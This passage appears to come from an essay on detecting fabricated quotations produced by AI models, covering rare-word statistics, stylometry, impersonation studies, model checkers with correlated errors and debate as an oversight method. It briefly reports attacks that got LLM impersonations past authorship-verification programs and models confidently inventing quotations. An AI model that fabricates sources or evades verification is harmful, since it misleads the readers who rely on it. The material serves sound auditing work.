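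Efron and Thisted reached this result with a model from ecology, in which animals of each species enter a trap at random but at a steady rate. Let n₁ be the number of words that occur once in the known works, n₂ the number that occur twice, and so on. Let t be the length of the new text divided by the length of the known works. Then

expected new words = n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …

For 429 words, t is 0.000485. The first term is 6.97 and the second is about 0.001, so only the first term matters for a text as short as a quotation. The same model predicts that a short text should reuse about 2n₂t of the words that appear only once in the author's known work, or 4.2 for 429 words.

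The calculation assumes that the new text is typical of the old text. Efron and Thisted warn that their results would not be valid if the discovery consisted entirely of business letters.

### A poem of 429 words

In November 1985 the Sunday Times printed a poem beginning "Shall I die? Shall I fly" and asked whether Shakespeare wrote it (Vickers 2009, *Prologue. Gary Taylor finds a poem*). Taylor, an editor of the Oxford edition of Shakespeare, had found the poem in a manuscript volume that credited it to Shakespeare. A Columbia professor told Time that it was "second-rate, hack work". Thisted and Efron tested its vocabulary in a 1987 paper, and *Shakespear’s New Poem* (2021) reproduces their tables.

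Nine of the poem's words appear nowhere else in Shakespeare, while the expected number for a genuine poem of this length is 6.97. About 27 percent of such poems would have nine or more by chance, so the result is no reason to reject this one. Whether it is a reason to accept the poem as Shakespeare's depends on how other poets' work scores. Thisted and Efron therefore ran three tests on this poem and on seven others, four by Shakespeare and one each by Jonson, Marlowe and Donne.

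One test counted all the words in a poem that Shakespeare used fewer than 100 times elsewhere. Another counted only the new words, those he used nowhere else, and adjusted the expected number to allow for the total from the first test. A third, the slope test, checked whether any surplus was concentrated among the rarest words by fitting a line to the logarithm of observed over expected counts, from new words up to those Shakespeare had used 99 times. In a genuine poem the line should be nearly flat.

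| Poem | New words | Expected | Slope | Slope test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonson | 8 | 7.1 | 0.229 | Fails |
| Marlowe | 10 | 10.1 | −0.323 | Fails |
| Donne | 17 | 8.1 | −0.138 | Fails |
| Shakespeare, *Cymbeline* | 7 | 7.1 | −0.047 | Passes |
| Shakespeare, Puck's verses | 1 | 4.0 | −0.050 | Passes |
| Shakespeare, *The Phoenix and the Turtle* | 14 | 7.9 | −0.127 | Passes |
| Shakespeare, a fourth sample | 7 | 8.2 | −0.034 | Passes |
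| "Shall I die?" | 9 | 8.7 | −0.075 | Passes |

The new-words test did badly. It rejected two of the four Shakespeare poems (Puck's verses and *The Phoenix and the Turtle*) and only one of the three by other poets. The total count also rejected two of the Shakespeare poems, and it rejected only Marlowe's among the other three. It rejected "Shall I die?" as well, which has 118 of the words it counts, against 95 expected.

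The slope test sorted all seven control poems correctly, and on that basis Thisted and Efron judged that the disputed poem, "Shall I die?", fits Shakespeare's usage about as well as the genuine ones. The perfect score depended on a narrow margin. Donne's poem failed with a slope of −0.138 and *The Phoenix and the Turtle* passed with −0.127, each with a standard error of about 0.09, so a slightly different cut-off would have put both on the same side. Few Shakespeare scholars today accept the disputed poem as his.

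The counts are also less reliable than they seem. Sams and Matthews, in *On the use of Thisted & Efron’s technique to determine authorship*, point out that Thisted and Efron listed "passed" among the words that Shakespeare used three times. The poem's metre and rhyme require the one-syllable "pass'd", which he used 45 times. The poem also uses "bare" as a noun, which Shakespeare never does elsewhere, but the concordance counts all uses of "bare" together. Sams and Matthews also calculate that smoothing the expected counts changed the poem's slope by 0.062, most of its total value. Their essay is an unfinished draft that, according to Matthews, contained major errors, so the calculation deserves less trust than the examples.

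Genre is a more serious problem for anyone checking quotations. Valenza (1991), in *Are the Thisted-Efron authorship tests valid?*, found that the tests' results agreed well across Shakespeare's plays, but poorly between his plays and his poems, and among Marlowe's plays. Joseph Rudman, in *Assumptions, Statistical Tests, and Non-traditional Authorship Attribution Studies -- Part II*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that an author's words are well mixed over time, which he considers plainly untrue. A preacher's only sermon on shipbuilding, for example, would fail the test even though he wrote it.

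### The same test on 30 words

A 30-word quotation credited to Shakespeare should contain 14,376 × 30 / 884,647 new words, or 0.49. If new words turn up independently, the chances are as follows:

| New words in 30 | Chance in a genuine quotation |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| One | 30% |
| Two or more | 9% |
| Three or more | 1.3% |

This test applies only to quotations that a search hasn't found, since a line from the known works contains no new words by definition. Rejecting every quotation with two or more new words would exclude 9 percent of the genuine ones. Suppose a batch holds 800 genuine and 200 fabricated quotations, none from the known works, and the model uses new words at twice Shakespeare's rate. The rule would then reject about 51 fabrications and 69 genuine quotations. Raising the threshold to three new words would keep nearly all the genuine quotations but also most of the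 fabrications. And since models tend to produce likely words, a fabrication may well have fewer new words than a genuine line, in which case the test would miss nearly all fabrications.

When little of an author's text survives, a genuine quotation from a lost work should contain more new words. If a Syriac writer were known from 10,000 words of text, 2,000 of which appeared only once, a genuine 30-word quotation should contain about six new words. One with none would occur by chance only about once in 400 times, so a lack of new words would be a real warning sign, perhaps of a patchwork. The auditor would have to count dictionary forms. Efron and Thisted treated "girl" and "girls" as different words, and in a language with many endings, most of the "new" words under that rule would be familiar words with unfamiliar endings. The calculation also ignores subject matter, which affects a small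 body of work even more than a large one.

### Clement's rare words in the Mar Saba letter

A central question in a long dispute over a Greek letter is whether it contains too few new words. The historian Morton Smith found the letter in 1958 while cataloguing books at Mar Saba, a monastery near Jerusalem. It was handwritten in the endpapers of a book printed in 1646. The heading attributes it to Clement of Alexandria, a Christian writer of about AD 200. The letter quotes a longer, secret version of the Gospel of Mark that no other source mentions. The manuscript has since disappeared, and only photographs remain.

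The handwriting can't establish whether the letter is authentic. Timo Paananen and Roger Viklund conclude in *An Eighteenth Century Manuscript* that it is indistinguishable from genuine eighteenth-century writing, which would rule out Smith as the scribe but not a much earlier forger. Peter Jeffery adds that no study of handwriting from after 1646 could show that the words are ancient. He says those who suspect forgery rely mostly on the letter's content, including its reuse of words and phrases from the gospels and Clement's authentic works.

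Andrew Criddle quantified that suspicion in *On the Mar Saba Letter Attributed to Clement of Alexandria* (1995). A new work by an author should normally contain more words the author has never used before than words the author has used only once before (hapaxes). For Shakespeare the expected ratio is 6.97 to 4.21, or about five to three. The Mar Saba letter reverses this pattern, with many of Clement's hapaxes and few new words. Criddle took this as a sign that a forger had collected Clement's rare words to make the imitation convincing, and had avoided words that Clement never used.

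Criddle's argument rested on a model of writing by the economist Herbert Simon. In that model, each word is either new, with some fixed probability, or a repeat of an earlier word, and the words used most often so far are the likeliest to recur. Solow and Smith (2009), in *A Statistical Problem Concerning the Mar Saba Letter*, considered the original analysis too casual. They set it out as a formal statistical test and also describe a more powerful one, meaning a test more likely to detect a forgery at the same risk of a false alarm. (This Smith is the statistician Woollcott Smith.)

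Even with better statistics, a short text contains so few of these words that misclassifying one can change the result. In an invented example using Shakespeare's ratio, 62 percent of the words that are either new or former hapaxes should be new. A short letter has 12 such words, but only four are new. Chance would produce four or fewer about 4 percent of the time, which many researchers would count as significant. If one of the supposed hapaxes turns out to be an editor's spelling, as with "passed", and is really new, the letter has five new words. Chance would produce five or fewer 12 percent of the time, so the result would no longer be significant.

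*1995 Andrew Criddle Paper* summarises the debate and lists further replies. The letter discusses some of Clement's favourite themes, so it would also contain his rare words. The expected ratio may differ between a letter and a treatise. Nobody has checked how often hapaxes cluster like this in genuine passages of Clement, which seems the most damaging gap because this control would be easy to run. A program could cut passages of the letter's length out of the authentic works, treat each as a new discovery and count how many have ratios as extreme as the letter's.

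Even a secure result would not show when the letter was written. *Critiquing Carlson, part 3* (2010) calls Criddle's analysis perhaps the best evidence against Clement's authorship, but notes that an ancient imitator could have produced the same pattern as a modern one. Some scholars now place the letter among Palestinian monks of the fifth to seventh centuries.

Scholars have also treated shared rare words as evidence of authorship rather than forgery. In 1989 Donald Foster tested an elegy printed in 1612 under the initials "W. S.". The poem passed all his tests for Shakespeare, as Craig (2002) reports in *Common-words frequencies, Shakespeare's style, and the Elegy by W. S*. Supporters of the attribution also cited rare words that the poem shared with Shakespeare's work. In 2002 Foster accepted that the dramatist John Ford wrote it. Since reused rare words can suggest either the author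 or a forger, they aren't evidence for either until they are compared with a control sample. Elliott and Valenza, who opposed Foster's attribution in *Glass Slippers and Seven-League Boots*, hold that tests of style can rule an author out more reliably than they can prove authorship, because many other writers may pass the same tests.

### Burrows's Delta and the length it needs

Most stylometry now relies on very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", which writers use without thinking and which depend less on the subject. The best-known measure is Delta, published by the literary scholar John Burrows in 2002. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, defines it as the average difference between two texts' z-scores for frequent words. A z-score measures how unusual a rate is:

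z = (rate in this text − average rate in the comparison texts) / standard deviation of the rate

Delta = average, over the chosen words, of |z in disputed text − z in author's works|

A low Delta means two texts use common words at similar rates. Among several candidate authors, the one with the lowest Delta is the most likely.

Suppose "the" averages 5 percent of all words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between authors. An author who uses it 5.5 percent of the time has a z-score of 1. If "the" occurs zero, one or two times in a 30-word quotation from that author, its rate is 0, 3.3 or 6.7 percent and its z-score is −10, −3.3 or 3.3, none of which is close to 1. About 18 percent of the author's 30-word passages would contain no "the", and Delta would average a hundred or more measurements this noisy.

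The sampling error of that rate is about 4 percentage points in a 30-word sample, many times the difference between authors. In 5,000 words it falls to 0.3 points, which is small enough to be useful. Maciej Eder, whose work on sample size Mikros recommends, found in experiments that the minimum sample is about 5,000 words for modern novels and about half that for Latin prose. A 30-word quotation is about 0.6 percent of the first minimum and 1.2 percent of the second.

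Accuracy depends on the language of a text as well as its length. Mikros describes an experiment in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek. Programs identified who wrote the English texts significantly more accurately, and the researchers attributed this to Greek's many word endings and freer word order. Latin and Sanskrit have no word for "the" and often use endings where English uses prepositions, so programs for these languages may work better if they count endings or short runs of letters.

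An auditor also needs to know which texts the author wrote. Jannidis (2024) distinguishes attribution, which picks an author from a list of candidates, from verification, which tests whether one person wrote two texts. Attribution requires texts of undoubted authorship for comparison. John Chrysostom, the most prolific of the Church Fathers, has so many works wrongly credited to him that they form a corpus of their own. Clérice and Glaise apply verification to those works in *Twenty-One Pseudo-Chrysostoms and More*, so the technique is already used in one of the fields at issue. But they test complete works, and a single sentence would be much harder to test.

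### Can a model pass for a particular author?

Even with enough text, stylometry would fail if models could reproduce an author's habits. Forensic linguists have studied whether models can do this, because criminals may use chatbots to impersonate people.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of a person's writing and told it to rewrite someone else's text in that style. They chose the writers to imitate from collections of emails by 76 people, text messages by 46 and tweets by 60. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to an assigned role with a checklist of features to copy, and in one version the model wrote its own checklist. Six verification programs then compared each imitation with the imitated writer's known work. In the Twitter collection, where text lengths were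 fixed, they compared about 500 words of disputed text with 2,000 of known text.

The programs rejected the imitations, some more accurately than they rejected genuine writing by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to the model's more varied and less predictable choice of words, which made its output unlike ordinary messages.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models, including Claude Opus, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They selected 100 of 3,227 reviewers for their especially consistent style. A program converted each review into an embedding designed to capture style, then measured the cosine distance between embeddings, which is small when two texts are alike. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average and two by different people were 0.37 apart,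 so they counted an imitation as successful if it came within 0.26 of the original. The measure worked well on human reviews, where a same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96 percent of the time.

Most of the models usually failed. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but Gupta and Ishihara found that it had copied sentences and phrases from the sample reviews far more than human authors repeat themselves. A fabricated quotation from an old text could likewise pass a test of style by reusing the author's own phrases, and phrase tracing would be the better way to catch it. Across all the models, imitation worked best for the most consistent writers. The 100 reviewers were unusually consistent, so an average reviewer would presumably have been harder to imitate.

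More elaborate methods can deceive verification programs more often than the simple prompts do. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks using open models succeeded in up to 78 percent of impersonation attempts. The simple prompts are the closer comparison for a quotation invented in answer to an ordinary question, because the chatbot has not been set up to deceive such a program.

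Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, found that trained classifiers could easily tell AI imitations of famous authors from the originals, although such authors might be easier to imitate because models have been trained on so much of their work. Three older models each wrote 300 poems in the style of each of two poets, Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and 3,000 tweets in the style of each of two politicians, Donald Trump and Barack Obama. A classifier that used only eight features did about as well as a large neural network. The most useful feature was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, which varied more in the human writing.

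This result is the most encouraging for an auditor because the tweets averaged only 15 to 20 words, as short as many quotations. But the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled tweets, and the perplexity scores came from a model trained on modern English. Few Syriac or Coptic authors left 3,000 comparable passages, and nobody has labelled a matching set of imitations.

All three studies used English. Mikros also cites a Japanese study in which OpenAI's o1 came closer to human style than the earlier GPT-4o, so results from older models may not hold for newer ones. None of these studies covers Sanskrit, Syriac, Coptic or any other ancient language. A model has probably learned much less about a minor Syriac author's habits than about Wordsworth's, which should make its imitations worse, but the shortage of genuine text also makes the author's style harder to measure.

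### Pooling quotations from one model

An auditor can get around the problem of length by treating many quotations as one text. Zeng and Nini similarly combined short messages by the same person. Two hundred quotations of 25 words make 5,000 words, enough for Delta. The quotations should all come from the same version of one model, be attributed to the same author and be in the original language.

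The unseen-words test works much better when quotations are pooled. A hundred 30-word quotations credited to Shakespeare, none found by a search, should together contain about 49 new words if genuine, and the total would rarely fall below 35 or above 63 by chance. A total of 90 would be strong evidence that something is wrong.

Pooling can also reveal repetition that no single quotation shows. Trump's 3,000 real tweets in Alsadhan's collection contain about 5,000 different words, while the 3,000 that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in his style contain about 630. The gap is partly because the models wrote only about economics and healthcare. It is still compatible with Zeng and Nini's finding that a model's vocabulary is unusually varied, because one answer can use varied words and still closely resemble the next thousand. Repeated phrases exposed the *Historia Augusta* in the same way. An auditor could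 pool a model's quotations separately for ten authors and check whether the pools resemble one another more than those authors' real works do. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that the quotations are real. Mikros found in his own experiment that GPT-4o's imitations of each literary author grouped together, so a model can keep its authors distinct without sounding like any of them.

Genuine quotations in the pool dilute the evidence of fabrication. Suppose a common particle makes up 5 percent of an author's words and 6 percent of the model's inventions. If a fifth of the quotations are fabricated, the particle's rate in the pool is 5.2 percent. Distinguishing that from 5 percent at two standard errors takes about 47,500 words, or 1,900 quotations of 25 words. Removing the quotations that a search has already found greatly reduces the number needed. With a nearly complete corpus and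 a good search, 81 percent of the remaining quotations would be fabricated, and about 116 would be enough. With the thin corpus described earlier, only 26 percent would be fabricated, and the auditor would need over 1,100. Delta should need fewer quotations because it combines many words, but the relative sample sizes would be similar.

Even a pool of genuine quotations would differ from the author's average page, because people quote striking sentences and ask about particular topics. The auditor should therefore compare the pool being audited with a second pool of quotations from the same author, taken from scholarly articles on similar subjects.

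A third pool could consist of certain fabrications. As Jung and Gonen's work with invented names suggests, a model will often answer questions about things that don't exist. An auditor could ask for lines from works that the author never wrote, and use the answers as a sample of the model's own style in that language. The fabricated share of the unfound quotations is then roughly

(rate in unfound pool − rate in genuine pool) / (rate in certain fabrications − rate in genuine pool)

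If a particle makes up 5 percent of the words in the genuine pool, 7 percent in the certain fabrications and 6 percent in the unfound quotations, about half of the unfound quotations are fabricated. With one particle and 5,000 words, the margin of error would run from about a sixth to five sixths, so the calculation would have to combine many different words. Nobody seems to have tried this on quotations. It would be most useful with a thin corpus, where the fabrication rate can't be estimated from search results.

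Even then, the result would be a share of the whole pool and wouldn't identify the fabricated quotations in it.

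## Using AI models as checkers

Pooled statistics can estimate how many quotations are fabricated, but an auditor usually wants to know whether each one is genuine. The auditor can ask a language model to answer from memory, compare the answers of several models, or give a model a corpus to search. An answer from memory deserves only as much weight as the model's past accuracy on similar texts justifies. Agreement between models adds evidence if they tend to make different mistakes. A search can return the source passage, which ordinary software can compare with the quotation word by word.

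### Checking from memory

To check a quotation from memory, an auditor shows a model the words and the passage reference and asks whether they belong together. Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026), in *Visual Sanad*, put this question to twelve models about 100 verses of the Quran in English. Each verse appeared once with its true reference and three times with a false one, which pointed to a nearby verse, a distant verse in the same chapter, or a verse elsewhere that shared some of its words. The models read each pair from an image and could answer "valid", "invalid" or "abstain". These are the results for six of them:

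| Model | False references accepted | True references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.2% | 35.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 81.6% | 10.8% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 99.2% | 0.3% |

MiniCPM approved almost everything, so its approval isn't useful evidence that a reference is correct. It gave nearly all its wrong answers with high confidence, and every model abstained on less than 1 percent of the images. GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, so a higher version number doesn't guarantee a better checker. GPT-4o accepted only 2.8 percent of the false references to a distant verse in the same chapter, but 24.2 percent of those to verses with shared words. Its memory was weakest on these near misses, which a corpus search handles easily.

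The wording around a quotation also affected the verdict. Adding a header such as "Verified Qur'anic Citation" raised InternVL's false acceptance rate from 68.7 to 89.3 percent but lowered Qwen's from 51.3 to 34.0 percent. When Abtahi and colleagues told Qwen to ignore headers and decoration, it became stricter but no better at telling true references from false ones. It accepted fewer false references, but its rejection rate for true ones rose from 35.7 to 46.0 percent. An auditor should therefore give a checker only the quoted words and the reference, without the chatbot's assurances.

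All the quotations in this test were real verses from a widely read translation of the Quran, so the test measures how well models catch misattributed quotations. Because the Quran is famous, a perfect score is little evidence that a model can check quotations from a Syriac homily. An auditor can run a similar test in any field by taking genuine quotations from printed editions, altering half of them, and checking whether the model treats the two halves differently. If it doesn't, it has no usable memory of those texts.

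*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a thirteen-team competition to check ordinary Arabic answers, some of which contained quotations, from memory. The rules limited models to 13 billion parameters and barred them from searching. In the first task, programs rated how likely each answer was to contain invented material. The best program rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Results were almost the same whether or not the programs had been trained on answers from the same models.

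The second task also asked programs to choose the correct answer from a list of six. The best scores, which average success at detecting errors and at choosing the answer, were 0.88 out of 1 on Islamic questions and 0.86 on mixed subjects. But these programs could see all six options before judging, and an auditor checking a doubtful quotation has no such list.

One team asked the same model two separate questions: which option was true, and which option the chatbot's answer matched. The team's program accepted the answer only if the two choices agreed. Something similar would work for quotations. The auditor can ask a model to recite the passage at a given reference before showing it the quotation, so that the quotation can't influence the recitation.

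*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) lists mistakes by one program built for the competition. The program accepted an answer that attributed a prayer to the prophet Hud, although the Quran attributes it to Shu'ayb (7:89). It correctly rejected an answer that gave the wrong name for the last of Muhammad's companions to die, but then chose the option with the same name. A checker can evidently reject a false statement without being able to supply the true one, so an auditor should not let it correct a quotation it has rejected.

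### When two checkers miss the same fabrication

A second checker seems to solve the problem of an unreliable first one. If each misses 20 percent of fabrications and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

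share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both miss rates at 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. In a batch with 200 fabrications, the results are:

| Correlation | Missed by both | Fabrications that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 4% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 20% | 40 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation by having 15 open models judge true and false statements from five datasets. Many of the models tended to answer yes regardless of the statement. After correcting for this, the correlation averaged 0.25, and a pair of models jointly accepted 13.3 percent of the false statements. In the worst case, 37 percent of the statements that both models accepted were false.

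Choosing models from different developers helped only slightly. In tests that read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its words, the correlation was 0.36 within a family of models and 0.26 between families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. Each checker's accuracy matters more. By the formula, two checkers that each miss 20 percent of false statements, with a correlation of 0.36, will both miss 9.8 percent. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that to 8.2 percent, while halving each checker's miss rate instead lowers it to 4.2 percent.

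An auditor can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This check revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that models shared in their written answers. It can't reveal the rest, in which both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. For Virgil's line about the ghost, an auditor could ask whether it reads *steteruntque* and, separately, whether it reads *steterunt*. Asking whether the line is in the second or third book of the *Aeneid* would not work, because Virgil used it in both.

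Adding more models has little effect once their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was still wrong 9 percent of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member.

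A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

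More accurate models tend to share more of their errors, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Two models in that study gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both got wrong, even though they came from different companies and had no publicly stated connection. An auditor therefore can't rule out shared errors by choosing models from different companies.

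None of these studies tested quotations from rare texts, where the problem is probably worse. If a Sanskrit poem is online in only one transcription, every model that has memorised a line learned it from there, including any typing errors. The models could all approve an error and reject the correct reading from a printed edition. Grondin's faulty PDF of the Gospel of Thomas could have this effect on saying 101. If the poem isn't online at all, every model has to judge the line by its resemblance to other Sanskrit poetry, and a good invention will look right to all of them. With correlations from 0.25 to 0.77, two checkers that each miss 20 percent of false quotations would both miss between 8 and 16 percent. Until somebody measures the rate for these texts, that range is more realistic than the 4 percent expected if the checkers' errors were independent.

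### Asking for the next line

Agreement is better evidence when models have to supply words than when they only answer yes or no. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that works cited by at least three models were nearly always real. There are so many ways to invent a title that three models will seldom invent the same one. Short, predictable names are the exception. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined programs that models wrote in Rust and found that 55 percent of the module names they invented came from more than one model. A plausible title for a Sanskrit commentary may be just as easy to guess, but ten consecutive words of its text are hard to guess unless they are a stock formula.

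An auditor can give several models the quotation, in separate sessions, and ask what comes next. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on the same principle, in which models gave inconsistent author lists for references they had invented but accurately recalled who wrote the real ones. If three models continue a Coptic sentence with the same ten words, the passage almost certainly exists somewhere, though perhaps only on a website that misquotes it. The auditor can also search for those ten words.

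If the continuations differ, the auditor learns little, because a genuine sentence from a text that no model has memorised would give the same result. The method can therefore confirm some quotations from widely copied texts but can't reject those from rare ones. Asking a single model the same yes-or-no question repeatedly is even less useful. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from models and found that 48 percent of one set of highly consistent answers to graduate-level science questions were wrong.

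### Why rare words defeat every model at once

The best evidence on how models handle rare vocabulary in an ancient language comes from the Galen study by Zainaldin and colleagues. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini translated the explanatory work very well, but they did worse on ten passages from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. Specialists, who didn't know which model had written each translation, gave the recipe translations an average of 79.9 out of 100.

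Two passages caused most of the difference. They averaged 33.8, while the other eight averaged 91.4. On one of them, ChatGPT scored zero, with thirteen errors that the specialists rated critical, and Claude scored 21.8. Most of the errors were in terms for minerals, plants and the properties of drugs. Some of these terms are uncertain even for specialists, but others have clear English equivalents.

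Zainaldin and colleagues then counted the rare terms in each passage, which they defined as dictionary forms that occur fewer than 50 times, if at all, in a corpus of ten million Greek words. Rare terms made up 41 and 43 percent of the two failed passages and no more than 24 percent of any other. Across the ten recipe passages, this share explained 94 percent of the variation in quality. Without the two worst passages it explained only 50 percent, so the study shows that passages full of rare terms are dangerous, but not how much each additional rare term lowers quality.

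Standard programs for scoring translations mostly missed the failures. COMET gave 73.3 out of 100 to the ChatGPT translation that the specialists had scored at zero, and COMET's average score was less than five points lower on the two failed passages. BERTScore's results correlated fairly well with the specialists' scores on the recipes but not at all on the explanatory work, where nearly every translation was good. An auditor who relied on such scores to decide which translations to trust could approve one that got almost every ingredient wrong.

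All three models failed on the same two passages, so consulting a second or third model would not have produced a good translation. It might have given a warning, though, since models that guess wrongly at a mineral may give different answers. Counting rare words gives a warning before any model reads the passage, and a program can do it for thousands of passages, but it is less precise for a single quotation. If an auditor set the threshold at 30 percent rare terms, about one 25-word quotation in ten would fall on the wrong side of it, even if rare terms were scattered at random.

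A checker that compares a chatbot's English quotation with a Greek or Syriac source must first translate the source correctly, so it is likely to fail on the same vocabulary. This could bias the audit against genuine quotations, because invented ones tend to consist of common words, while a real line from a medical book may contain four terms that the checker can't translate. The count also needs a large corpus with dictionary forms. Coptic and Syriac have much smaller ones than Greek, so the cut-off of 50 would have to be lower. The study used models from 2025. Newer ones may translate more of the vocabulary correctly, but their accuracy still depends on how often it appears in their training text.

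### Withholding a verdict when the votes split

Disagreement within a panel of models can be useful because it shows which quotations need another kind of check. Rushdi and colleagues tested this on development data from IslamicEval, the competition on Quran and hadith quotations. They combined outputs that others had published with new runs of models from different families, for seven runs in all. Their program measured how far the seven disagreed about each quotation and withheld a verdict when the disagreement was too great.

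The program beat the best competition score when it abstained on 14 percent of the cases, though that score came from a different set of quotations. When it abstained on 44 percent, it was correct on 94 percent of the rest. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 quotations would have 440 without a verdict and about 34 wrong verdicts among the other 560.

The data came from the competition's third task, which was to correct false quotations. Often the right response was that there was no original to restore, so 94 percent does not mean that the seven runs could restore the original wording that often.

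The program's threshold for abstaining also has to account for luck, since a low error rate in a small sample may not last. Rushdi and colleagues set the threshold on a calibration sample of labelled cases, using a statistical limit called the Clopper–Pearson bound. Suppose the program judges 100 calibration cases and gets six wrong. If its true error rate were 11.5 percent, it would make six or fewer mistakes only 5 percent of the time. The auditor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 11.5 percent.

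That calculation is too optimistic if the auditor tries several thresholds and keeps the one that looks best. Seven votes on a yes-or-no question can split 7–0, 6–1, 5–2 or 4–3, so there are four possible thresholds. The auditor can correct for this with the union bound, which divides the 5 percent risk among the four, leaving 1.25 percent for each. With six mistakes in 100, the limit then rises to 13.6 percent.

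This limit applies only to new quotations that resemble the calibration sample. Seven models may agree about the Quran and the famous hadiths because these texts appear often in training data and all seven have memorised them. The models may agree just as closely about a Syriac homily that none of them has memorised, because they have all learned the same general style of homilies, and the error rate could then be far higher.

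The auditor would therefore have to recalibrate the threshold in each field. To show with 95 percent confidence that the program's error rate is at most 6 percent, the auditor would need at least 49 labelled cases that the program judges, all of them correctly. If the program abstains on 44 percent of quotations, an expert would have to label about 88 to provide those 49, and more if the program makes any errors. One specialist could manage this, but the auditor would have to retest the threshold whenever the models change.

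### Debate before a judge who can't read the source

Even after a program has found a quotation's exact words in the source, somebody may have to decide what the words mean. Two models can debate the question, arguing for opposite answers in front of a judge who has not read the source. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

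The early experiments used questions about English short stories that only the debaters could read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters, and judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for either side. The following year, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. A program marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, so the judge knew which words were really in the story. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate, and model judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent.

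Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks later in 2024. Debate worked better than a single adviser, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from one model. Nobody seems to have tested debate on an ancient text.

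Sanskrit philosophy is a suitable case, because a search can confirm that a sentence is in the text even when it states an opponent's view. One model quotes the sentence and argues that the author believed it. The other quotes the phrase that introduces it as an objection, along with the author's reply a few lines later. A program confirms that all three passages are in the text, and the judge can see that the author rejected the view.

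However, the program can confirm only the Sanskrit, and the judge reads a translation. If both debaters misunderstand a technical term in the same way, neither will object to the mistake. They may also both overlook the reply. Correlated errors are as much of a problem in a debate as in a vote, although a model trying to win has more reason to keep looking.

Debate can't establish that a quotation exists. If the source isn't digitised, the program has nothing to compare the words with, and both models can invent supporting passages. If the source is digitised, searching it is easier than running a debate. Debate is therefore worth trying on confirmed quotations whose context might change their meaning, such as lines from philosophical disputes, dialogues and legal arguments.

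### Agents that search archives

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a catalogue and deciding what to try next after each result. To check a quotation, it can try other spellings of the author's name, find out which edition uses the numbering in the reference, search for parts of the line and read the surrounding page. It should report where the passage appears and copy out the words. A separate program can then compare that copy with the source file, so when the agent finds a quotation, confirming it does not depend on the agent's memory or judgement.

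*Fanar-Sadiq*, the Islamic question-answering system mentioned earlier, uses a simple version of this. Its model classifies each question and passes requests for a verse to a database tool, which returns the stored text unchanged. The classification was correct for 90.1 percent of 700 test questions, so up to one request in ten may go to the wrong tool. An auditor who always wants the same check can skip the classification.

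An auditor should take more care when an agent reports that it found nothing, because it may have stopped too early or failed to open a file. The auditor should keep a log of the agent's searches and measure its recall like that of any other search program.

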